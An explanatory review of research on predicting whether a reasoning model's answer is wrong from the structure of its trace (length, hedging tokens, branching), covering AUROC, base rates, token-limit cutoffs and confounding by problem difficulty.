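# Predicting wrong answers from the structure of a reasoning model's trace

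## What is a structural monitor, and how is it scored?

A structural monitor is a rule or small classifier that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong, using only the form of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. It may count the words in that reasoning, or the times the model dropped one approach and started another. It does not check whether the steps are true. Most experiments on these monitors used open models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which newer systems have overtaken.

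### Reasoning models and their traces

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. A trace is the text of that reasoning for one attempt at one problem. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. The researchers gave a base model questions with checkable answers and a template with one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. They then applied reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, and did not constrain the reasoning inside the tags.

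During this training, the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the precursor of DeepSeek-R1, grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, as the model broke off and went back over earlier steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had prescribed the digressions and rechecking, which emerged from training for right answers, so it is at least plausible that their pattern carries some information about whether an answer is right. But Guo and colleagues also reported that DeepSeek-R1 writes more tokens on complex tasks than on simple ones, so a long trace may only indicate a hard problem.

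People want a warning because outside a benchmark they have no answer key. Someone who asks a model to translate a program into another language usually cannot tell at a glance whether the translation works, and a full check may take as much work as doing the job by hand. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) studies confidence signals because they help users decide which outputs to trust. A monitor flags an answer when it classifies that answer as probably wrong. The user can then check the answer by hand, ask the model again or throw the answer away.

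The monitor's warning is only about the answer. A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured how often this happened on synthetic grade-school math problems, where a program can verify every step. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was 0.5% at a reasoning depth of 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. A structural monitor fitted to predict right answers would count these answers as successes.

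### Four sources of warning

The form of the trace is one of four places to look for signs of a wrong answer. A structural feature is a number that describes this form, such as the length of the trace, how much it branches, or how often one kind of step follows another. A short program can compute some of these features by counting. Others also need only the text of the trace but take much more computation. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) redrew each trace as a tree, and they needed other language models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-235B) to decide where each piece of reasoning belonged.

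Content is the meaning of the steps. A person, a second model, or the same model on a second pass can read the trace for mistakes. In *ReasonOps* (2026), models that reread their own traces did badly at predicting whether the answer was correct. They predicted "correct" at similar rates for right and wrong traces. When distinguishing better from worse attempts at the same problem, they scored 0.512, where 0.5 is guessing. A model's stated confidence also counts as content. The prompt has to be changed to ask for it, as Devic and colleagues point out, while trace length is available with any answer.

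The line between form and content is not perfectly sharp. Fang and colleagues had a language model label each piece of a trace by its function, such as "mental execution" for stepping through code by hand, and used the share of each label as a feature. These labels are structural because they record what kind of step the reasoning model took, not whether the step was right.

Some methods use token probabilities or internal activations, which don't appear in the text. A language model draws each token from a probability distribution, and a spread-out distribution suggests that the output could easily have been different. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that applies this idea when the model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. The method averages all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead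 of using the digit the model printed. Other methods train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) calls both kinds of method internal probing.

The remaining source is agreement among the answers when the user runs the same problem several times. The simplest form, self-consistency, takes a majority vote. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* used four attempts per question in its experiments, and 32 on AIME problems. Semantic entropy, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes, first groups the samples by meaning, so that two wordings of one answer count together. It then computes the entropy over the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. The entropy is zero when every sample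 falls in one group, and it grows as the samples spread across groups.

Form and content can be measured from the text of one trace. Agreement requires the text of several traces, and each extra trace takes about as much compute as the original answer. Probabilities and activations require access to the model itself. Some methods combine these sources. For example, TRACT, the method in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), samples several traces and checks only whether the wording of each trace stabilizes and whether the traces converge on the same vocabulary.

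The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in 2026 that reasoning traces "really are just text", emitted into a scratchpad before the answer. But companies with closed models tend to withhold that text. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, customers never receive the raw trace. They get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, though the response includes the exact number of reasoning tokens. An outsider can therefore measure the length of a hidden OpenAI trace but not its branching, which partly explains why researchers in this area work mostly with open models.

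### The prediction task

Fang and colleagues define the task formally, and this version changes only their notation slightly. A model writes a trace t for a problem p. The label y(p, t) is 1 if the answer that follows is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The feature vector f(t) is a list of numbers computed from the trace. A classifier g turns that list into a score, g(f(t)), which should be high when y is 1 and low when y is 0. The monitor flags the answer if the score falls below a chosen threshold.

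To fit g, the researcher collects M traces with known labels and picks the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/M) Σ ℓ( g(f(tᵢ)), yᵢ )

Here ℓ is a penalty for scores that disagree with the label. The answer key is needed only to fit the monitor, on problems whose answers are already known. Only experiments can show whether a monitor fitted on easy benchmark tasks still works on harder ones.

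The classifiers are deliberately simple. Fang and colleagues used random forests, each combining the outputs of 50 decision trees, because they wanted to test the features rather than the power of the classifier. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, on 43 numbers per trace: the total token count, the shares of six kinds of thinking, and the 36 rates at which one kind follows another. A monitor based on length alone needs almost no fitting, because a rule such as "flag anything over 10,000 tokens" has only one number to choose.

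A structural monitor does not take the problem p as an input to f(t), although p does affect the trace.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

Because the monitor hunts for errors, a wrong answer counts here as the "positive" case, the thing to detect. (Many papers code it the other way round, which swaps some of the numbers below.) Five quantities then describe a monitor at a fixed threshold:

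- The base rate, b, is the share of all answers that are wrong before anyone applies a monitor.
- Recall, r, is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate, q, is the share of correct answers that the monitor flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers, flagged or not, that the monitor puts on the right side.

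Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one class of answers, so the mix of right and wrong does not enter into them. Precision and accuracy depend on the mix. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, writes both as functions of the base rate, which in the letters used here gives:

precision = rb / (rb + q(1 − b))

accuracy = rb + (1 − q)(1 − b)

Suppose a monitor flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. We run it on 1,000 answers from an easy test set, where 10% are wrong, and on 1,000 from a hard one, where 80% are wrong.

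| | Easy set (10% wrong) | Hard set (80% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 70 of 100 | 560 of 800 |
| Correct answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 40 of 200 |
| Precision | 70/250 = 28% | 560/600 = 93% |
| Accuracy | 790/1,000 = 79% | 720/1,000 = 72% |
| Accuracy of a rule that ignores the trace | 90% (never flag) | 80% (always flag) |
| Unflagged answers that are correct | 720/750 = 96% | 160/400 = 40% |

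Both columns describe the same monitor. On the easy set, almost three in four flags are false alarms, but an unflagged answer is very likely right. On the hard set, a flagged answer is nearly always wrong, and an unflagged one is still more likely wrong than right. Checking only the flagged answers would therefore work well on the easy set but badly on the hard set.

Accuracy is the most misleading measure in the table. It falls from 79% to 72% on the harder tasks, even though the monitor separates right from wrong answers equally well on both sets. On both sets, it is also lower than the accuracy of a trivial rule that ignores the trace. With these values of r and q, accuracy is 0.8 − 0.1b, so the monitor beats both trivial rules only when b, the share of wrong answers, is between about 22% and 73%. Outside that range, a monitor can still be quite useful even though it is less accurate than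 a trivial rule.

Conversely, a useless monitor can look excellent. In one comparison, Fang and colleagues trained a random forest on traces from several difficulty levels and tested it on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the easiest problems in CRUXEval, a benchmark that asks for the output of short Python functions. Its accuracy was 94%, but its F1 score for wrong answers, which combines precision and recall, was 0.00, so it caught no errors. DeepSeek-R1 solves about 94% of those problems, so a monitor that never flagged an answer would be about as accurate.

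Swings like the one in the table are realistic. On SAFIM, a benchmark of programs with missing blocks, DeepSeek-R1 failed on 31% of single problems and on 83% of the tasks that Fang and colleagues built by chaining two problems together. Comparing a monitor's accuracy at one level with its accuracy at another means little without the base rate for each. One remedy is to fix the proportion of right and wrong traces in advance. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* kept equal numbers of each, 9,132 traces in all, so that guessing scores 50%. This makes accuracy easier to interpret, but the test set is unlike the traces a deployed monitor would receive.

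### AUROC

The more common remedy is to drop the threshold and ask only how well the monitor ranks answers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it out over pairs of one correct answer a and one wrong answer b, with scores S, and counts a tie as half:

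AUROC = Pr(Sₐ > S_b) + ½ Pr(Sₐ = S_b)

Suppose a monitor treats shorter traces as more likely to be correct. Three correct answers have traces of 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, and two wrong ones have traces of 5,000 and 9,000. Matching each correct answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct answer has the shorter trace in every pair except the one that matches 6,000 tokens with 5,000, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

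The monitor in the table gives only two scores, flagged and unflagged. Given one correct and one wrong answer, it ranks them correctly when it flags only the wrong one, which happens in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of pairs. Another 38% of pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75. This calculation doesn't use the base rate, so the AUROC is the same on the easy and hard sets.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested this property by simulation. They drew samples of 10,000 cases with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, and kept the score distribution of each class fixed. AUROC stayed constant, but precision at the same point on the curve fell from 0.87 at a ratio of 1:9 to 0.39 at 1:99. Li resampled real records of 6,214 people arrested in Florida so that the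 share who reoffended ranged from 8% to 83%, and found that AUROC varied the least of 18 measures.

Another reason Devic and colleagues prefer AUROC is that it measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one.

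The guarantee holds only if the score distributions for right answers and for wrong answers each stay the same. Harder problems can easily change them, for instance if a model writes long traces even when it answers correctly. Devic and colleagues found that the AUROC of trace length tends to drop on difficult subsets where models are mostly wrong. Such a drop is evidence about the monitor, unlike the fall from 79% to 72% in the table.

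The number of false alarms a user should expect depends on the threshold and the base rate, so it can't be read from AUROC alone. AUROC also depends on whether the paired attempts answer the same question. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a signal based on token probabilities scored 0.799 when the pairs mixed different questions and 0.583 when both attempts answered the same one.

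## Do wrong answers come with longer traces?

Wrong answers usually come with longer traces. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) ran two small open models from 2025 ten times on each of about 15,000 math questions, half from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and half from MATH (competition problems). For both models, traces that ended in a wrong answer were longer on average on both sets, and more than twice as long on MATH.

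| Model | Questions | Mean tokens, correct | Mean tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GSM8K | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | MATH | 2,460 | 6,106 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | GSM8K | 667 | 842 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | MATH | 2,907 | 6,521 |

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also found that wrong answers came with longer traces on three math datasets, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other studies with the same result. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), traces shorter than 256 tokens led to the right answer more than 80% of the time, while traces longer than 1,024 tokens did so less than 30% of the time.

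Right and wrong traces overlap a lot in length, though, which averages don't show. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 450 traces from each of four open models on problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. They sorted each model's traces by length and divided them into ten equal groups.

| Model | Accuracy, shortest tenth | Accuracy, best tenth | Accuracy, longest tenth |
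|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 93% | 44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 91% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | 84% | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93% | 100% | 84% |

If a monitor flagged the longest tenth of DeepSeek-R1's traces, 25 of the 45 flagged answers would be wrong, but the monitor would catch only about a quarter of the model's errors. The same rule would not help with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, whose answers were slightly more accurate on its longest traces than on average. None of the four models was most accurate on its shortest tenth of traces. Each group has only 45 traces, so a single answer changes its accuracy by about two percentage points, and the small differences between groups mean little.

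### Length as a confidence score

Devic and colleagues asked how well trace length ranks individual answers. They tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. All six derive from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, which had no reasoning training, so they could be compared with the original models. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, mostly on general knowledge, medicine and science.

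The comparison signal was the model's stated confidence. Depending on the prompt, the model gave a phrase such as "highly likely", a number from 0 to 100, or up to five candidate answers with a confidence for each. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the ten datasets and the three prompts.

| Model | Length | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
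| iw-SFT-32B | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.649 |

In the six reasoning models, trace length predicts wrong answers about as well as stated confidence does. Its AUROC is within three points in all six and slightly higher in four. In the 32B model without reasoning training, it is more than eight points lower. Length also works when the prompt asks only for an answer and not for confidence, with its average AUROC changing by half a point or less in three of the 32B models.

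An AUROC of 0.73 still means that the wrong answer has the shorter trace in roughly one pair out of four. The averages also hide wide variation between datasets. For the four 32B reasoning models, length scored 0.72 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, but only 0.55 to 0.64 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that these models got wrong more than half the time.

To combine the two signals, Devic and colleagues put them on a common scale. They subtracted each signal's mean over the dataset and divided by its standard deviation. With the sign of length reversed, so that a high score always means "probably correct", the combined score is

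score = (confidence − mean confidence) / SD of confidence − (length − mean length) / SD of length

The sum can be computed without an answer key, using a batch of answers to estimate the means and standard deviations. It was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 cases, where a case is one 32B reasoning model on one dataset with one prompt. The gain suggests that trace length provides some information that the model's stated confidence doesn't. Among answers with the same stated confidence, those with longer traces were less often right.

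Length can become a better predictor of wrong answers during training even without the length division in GRPO, which might otherwise explain the effect. Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that divides the training signal for each response by the response's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and a model could learn to write longer responses when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. The AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO.

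This experiment explains only part of the result, because a gain of three points is much smaller than most in the table. All six reasoning models in the table also learned from traces written by DeepSeek-R1, directly or through one intermediate step, and may have inherited its tendencies. Devic and colleagues raise this possibility for Skywork-OR1 and warn that some findings may apply only to models based on Qwen.

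### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues trace the effect to "forking" tokens, words such as "maybe" and "wait" that tend to appear where the text could easily have gone another way. They identified these tokens by measurement, without judging what the words mean:

1. They let the model answer the questions while sampling each token at random according to its probability.
2. At every position they computed the entropy over the 30 likeliest next tokens, which is high when several continuations are about equally likely.
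3. For each token in the vocabulary, they averaged the entropy over all the positions where that token appeared.
4. They dropped tokens that appeared in fewer than 20 responses, because a rare token may just be a candidate answer to one question. They kept the 50 tokens with the highest average for each dataset.

Some of the high-entropy words listed for Skywork-OR1 express doubt, such as "perhaps", "wait" and "maybe", but others, such as "yeah", "outline" and "also", do not.

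In the proposed mechanism, the model is more likely to write a forking token when no continuation is clearly the most probable. An alternative approach or another check often follows, which adds text. Traces with many forks are therefore long, and they also come from questions on which the model was unsure. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning training raises the entropy of a small minority of tokens. Devic and colleagues cite this result and conjecture that this is how reinforcement learning makes a model explore.

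The measurements fit this account. In the reasoning models, the rank correlation between the number of forking tokens and trace length had a median above 0.8 across the ten datasets. For OpenThinker2-32B, counting the 50 tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. For Skywork-OR1, the figures were 0.699 and 0.693. In the Qwen model without reasoning training, both AUROCs were below 0.6.

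Even the count of a single word can predict wrong answers well. "Maybe" was the best single token for OpenThinker2 on seven of the ten datasets, although the researchers picked it after seeing the scores, which inflates its result. A fairer test used the same six words throughout ("maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or"). The average score for their total count was within two points of the score for trace length in all four 32B reasoning models.

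A longer trace contains more of almost every common word, so a count of hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" may predict errors only because it is a noisy measure of length. Althoubi (2026) argues this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. Althoubi then ranked the traces by length and by hedge count, and kept only the part of the count's rank that length could not predict. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

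This shows that the count doesn't help predict wrong answers once the length is known, at least for this model and benchmark. The mechanism could still be right, because if forks make traces long, controlling for length also removes the effect of forks. Separating the two would require an experiment that changes the number of forks and measures whether length and accuracy change too.

Other studies found some differences in wording between right and wrong answers after accounting for length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) grouped responses of similar length and found that, within each group, the wrong ones contained more recalculation of numbers and more self-contradiction. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) used a regression to control for length, model and puzzle. On H-ARC, a set of grid puzzles, correct traces had about 0.4 fewer hedges per 1,000 characters than wrong ones.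 On another task, Cortes, the estimated difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Does length need reasoning training to work?

Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training "fundamentally alters" the relation between length and accuracy. Althoubi tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace using the same weights. Comparing the two modes therefore holds everything constant except the trace. Althoubi ran the 8B and 32B versions in both modes, and added two Olmo-3 models with reasoning training and two Gemma-3 models without it. Each of the eight configurations answered every problem eight times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

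| Configuration | Writes a reasoning trace | AUROC of length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | no | 0.929 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | yes | 0.897 |
| Gemma-3-12B | no | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 0.865 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | yes | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | no | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | no | 0.838 |

The average is 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it. Althoubi had predicted in writing that length would work better with reasoning, and counts this as a failed prediction. With the same weights, turning reasoning on helped a little, by 0.030 at 8B and 0.011 at 32B. But the Qwen3 models had reasoning training whether or not reasoning is switched on, so only the Gemma results are direct evidence on whether such training is necessary. For models that write no separate trace, "length" means the length of the whole response, including any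 working shown.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement between the two studies to answer format. Devic and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice and short factual questions, and Althoubi argues that response length barely varies on these. Competition problems require step-by-step work, and harder ones require more, so length varies widely even in a model without reasoning training. In Althoubi's data, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on three open-ended math benchmarks and from 0.521 to 0.798 on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

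Guessing also holds scores down on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. Its accuracy is a, and a random pick is right with probability c. The share of questions to which it knows the answer is then

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so even an ideal signal can only tie when it compares them. Since ties count as half, no signal based on the model's output can score above

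K/a + ½ (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. That makes K about 0.18 and the ceiling 0.735, so an AUROC of 0.65 on this test would be closer to the best achievable score than it looks. The ceiling matters much less for strong models. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, it is 0.927 on the same questions.

Format is a good explanation for the difference between the two sets of scores, but it does not explain everything in Devic and colleagues' data. Their base and reasoning models answered the same questions in the same format, and length still predicted wrong answers better in the reasoning models. Several of their highest scores also came from multiple-choice tests, such as 0.829 on MMLU, which is above the top of Althoubi's multiple-choice range.

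The two studies are consistent if trace length predicts wrong answers only when it varies enough, and if either the problem or the model's training can produce that variation. Almost any capable model writes derivations of varying length on competition problems, but on trivia questions length varies only if the model has learned to deliberate before it answers. Neither study compared a model before and after reasoning training on competition problems, which would be the most direct test.

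The grading also differed. Althoubi graded by exact match with the answer key, while Devic and colleagues used another language model as the judge. Santilli and colleagues (2025), whom Althoubi cites, showed that a length-biased grader can distort the AUROC of length, because predicting the grader's mistakes then counts as predicting wrong answers. This matters less for multiple-choice questions, where the judge has little to interpret.

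The figures near 0.9 come from a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, and trace length predicted wrong answers less accurately on unfamiliar benchmarks in all eight configurations. Those figures are closer to the best case than to what a user should expect on new tasks.

### Easy questions, hard questions and repeated attempts

Length would be little help in judging a particular attempt if it only reflected how hard the question is. Su and colleagues examined this by sorting the ten attempts at each question from shortest to longest and computing accuracy at each rank. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, accuracy rose slightly and then fell, peaking at the second-shortest attempt in two of them and at the fourth-shortest in the other. In the remaining combination, DeepScaleR on MATH, the shortest attempt was the most accurate. So, apart from the very shortest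 attempts, longer attempts at the same question tended to be wrong more often. Devic and colleagues also found that length remained informative among questions of similar difficulty.

Across questions, traces get longer as difficulty rises, but only up to a point. Su and colleagues called a question "easy" for a model if all ten attempts were right, and "hard" if all ten were wrong. DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on MATH questions that were easy for both it and R1-Distill. On more demanding questions, which were easy for it but not for R1-Distill, it averaged 2,833 tokens and still got every attempt right.

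This pattern was inconsistent on questions that a model could not solve. DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens on the MATH questions that both models always failed, but 6,646 on those that only R1-Distill always failed, so its traces were shorter on questions it never solved than on some it did. R1-Distill showed the opposite, with longer traces on the questions that both models always failed than on those that only DeepScaleR always failed. Su and colleagues call short attempts at questions that are too hard "underthinking".

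A monitor that relies on length can't catch wrong answers with short traces without also flagging many correct answers. On questions that a model never answered correctly, the average trace lengths were spread across the whole range instead of clustering at the top. This may partly explain why the AUROC of length tends to drop on the hardest subsets.

### What a long trace contains

A model may write a long trace because it is trying one candidate answer after another. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counted the intermediate guesses that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, made in each trace before settling on its final answer. On MATH-500, the median length was 252 tokens for traces with no intermediate guesses and more than 1,000 for traces with more than six. This fits the explanation, though the relation was less clear on other benchmarks, where length varied widely between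 problems.

Traces can also grow longer after a mistake. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) located the first error in each wrong trace. Most of these errors came early, and most of the extra length came after them. The later steps were coherent and plausible, but they followed from a false premise. A model in this position isn't searching in any useful sense, and more tokens are unlikely to lead it to the right answer.

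Some models routinely write longer traces than they need. Zhai and colleagues took traces that had led to correct answers, cut them off after each successive step, and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, QwQ-32B could still answer correctly without the last 91% of its steps on average, and DeepSeek-R1 without the last 69%. *Correct, Concise and Complete* describes a trace in which a model reached the right answer and then checked it seven more times.

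Zhai and colleagues propose an explanation for why trace length predicts errors in some models but not in others. They argue that an unusually long trace from DeepSeek-R1 or its distilled version means the model is struggling. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking write long traces for nearly everything, and much of the extra text is "idle", meaning it neither advances the solution nor damages it. If they are right, a length threshold tuned on one model could fail badly on another.

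Literal repetition was far more common in long traces that never reached an answer than in those that did, according to *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026). The study ran seven small open models, all released in 2025, on programming tasks with a limit of 32,000 tokens. It defined a loop as at least 2,000 characters at the end of the trace that repeat the same text at least three times. Of the traces that used up the whole limit without reaching an answer, 94% ended in a loop. Of those that ran past 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer, 99% had no loop.

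Loops therefore explain very little of the length of traces that finish. They may also be less common in ordinary use. Twist and colleagues had the models pick the most likely token at every step, and note that loops could be more or less frequent under other settings. Devic and colleagues had to abandon the same setting for OpenThinker3-7B because the model got stuck in loops.

### Traces that run out of tokens

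Every experiment limits how much a model may write. A trace that hits the limit usually has no proper answer, so the grader marks it wrong. Cut-off traces are also the longest, so they count as evidence that long traces tend to be wrong, even if the model would have solved the problem with a higher limit.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) gave a model 512 tokens for each GSM8K problem. The model correctly answered 99.0% of the problems it finished within the limit and 31.8% of those it did not. A monitor based on length would do very well on this test, but mostly by detecting which traces hit the limit.

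A little algebra shows how much this can inflate AUROC. Suppose a share t of the wrong answers comes from cut-off traces, and every correct answer comes from a finished one. Length then ranks each cut-off trace correctly against every correct answer. If A is the AUROC of length among finished traces, the overall figure is

AUROC = t + (1 − t)A

With A = 0.65 and t = 0.4, the result is 0.79, so a weak signal becomes a fairly good one without any change in how the model reasons.

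Token limits could affect several of the results above. Devic and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens in their main tests. Su and colleagues used a limit of about 8,000, and wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000, so many of those traces must have ended at or near the limit. The limit also shrinks the differences between the averages for their hardest questions, which makes any "underthinking" there harder to judge.

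Zhai and colleagues report a limit of 8,192 tokens, but the longest tenth of Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces averaged 8,898 words. That many words would not fit within the limit, so it can't have applied to this model as described. If it did apply to DeepSeek-R1, some of the contrast between the two models may come from cut-off traces rather than from struggle or idleness.

The limit is much less of a problem for Althoubi's main result, because fewer than 1% of the traces on MATH-500 reached it in any configuration. But on AIME problems, between 8% and 11% of the traces from the four reasoning configurations did.

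Raising the token limit does not always keep traces from being cut off. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tested a distilled model on 50 problems from MATH-500. A limit of 600 tokens cut off 58% of the traces, and a limit of 4,096 still cut off 22%. At the higher limit, the lengths fell into two clusters, with 22 traces ending before 750 tokens and 11 running past 4,000. These data don't show how long the cut-off traces would have become.

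For a monitor that judges answers, the most useful figure is the AUROC among finished traces, because users can already see when no answer arrived. Cut-off traces tend to come from the hardest problems, so excluding them lowers the base rate of errors. Reporting the share of cut-off traces for each dataset alongside the AUROC lets readers allow for this.

An experimenter can also make the model answer when it reaches the limit. Twist and colleagues inserted the end-of-reasoning marker after a set number of tokens. A moderate limit raised the average accuracy of NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B by almost 20 percentage points compared with letting it run on. Many of its endless traces had evidently got far enough for the model to write a working program, so not all of them were failures of reasoning.

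## Does the monitor read the attempt, or only how hard the problem is?

Reasoning models tend to write longer traces and give more wrong answers on hard problems. A monitor that flags long traces can therefore score well just by picking out the hard problems, even if length doesn't predict which attempts at a given problem will fail. The same is true of any structural feature that grows with difficulty, such as the number of approaches the model abandons.

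Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each. It gets the easy problem right nine times and the hard one twice. Every trace on the easy problem has 1,000 tokens, and every trace on the hard one has 8,000. Within either problem, length can't separate right from wrong, because all ten traces are equally long. But a pooled evaluation mixes all 20 attempts. Matching each of the 11 correct answers with each of the 9 wrong ones gives 99 pairs:

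| Correct answer comes from | Wrong answer comes from | Pairs | Shorter trace | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 72 | The correct one | 72 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 16 | Tie | 8 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 2 | The wrong one | 0 |

The AUROC is 84.5/99, or 0.85. But if the monitor were used to pick the best of the ten attempts at the hard problem, its pick would be right 20% of the time, the same as a random choice.

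### Two parts of a pooled AUROC

Bulut writes the pooled AUROC as a weighted average of two values:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both attempts are from the same problem. The within-problem value is the AUROC over those pairs, and the between-problem value is the AUROC over the rest. In the example, 25 of the 99 pairs share a problem, so λ is about 0.25. The within-problem value is 0.5 and the between-problem value is 72/74, or about 0.97.

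A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so every within-problem pair is a tie and the within-problem value is exactly 0.5. To do reliably better than that, a monitor must use something that differs between attempts.

Many experiments give the model one attempt per problem. No two attempts then share a problem, so λ is zero and the within-problem part has no weight. Difficulty alone could therefore have produced any pooled AUROC, however high.

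Extra attempts at each problem make it possible to measure AUROC within problems, but they barely change the pooled AUROC. If a model attempts each of n problems equally often, λ, the share of pairs that come from the same problem, is at most 1/n. So on a benchmark of 500 problems, at least 99.8% of pairs mix different problems, however many attempts there are. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, an average of 99.05% of pairs mixed different questions, so the low AUROC of token probabilities within questions barely affected the pooled AUROC.

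### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut tested how high an AUROC difficulty alone can produce, using a public collection of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 generations on 91,573 math problems. Bulut scored each attempt by the share of other attempts at the same problem that were right, using nothing from the attempt's own trace. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was either 1 or 0. The score still had an AUROC of 0.873.

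On GPQA-Diamond, the same kind of score reached 0.917 in a test of 16,384 samples from Llama-3.3-70B, a model without reasoning training, on 64 questions. Published papers report AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95 for probes that predict correctness from a model's activations, but according to Bulut, none of them compares its probe with a question-only baseline. Althoubi's AUROCs for trace length on MATH-500 are in the same range, and by themselves they don't show that length distinguishes one attempt from another.

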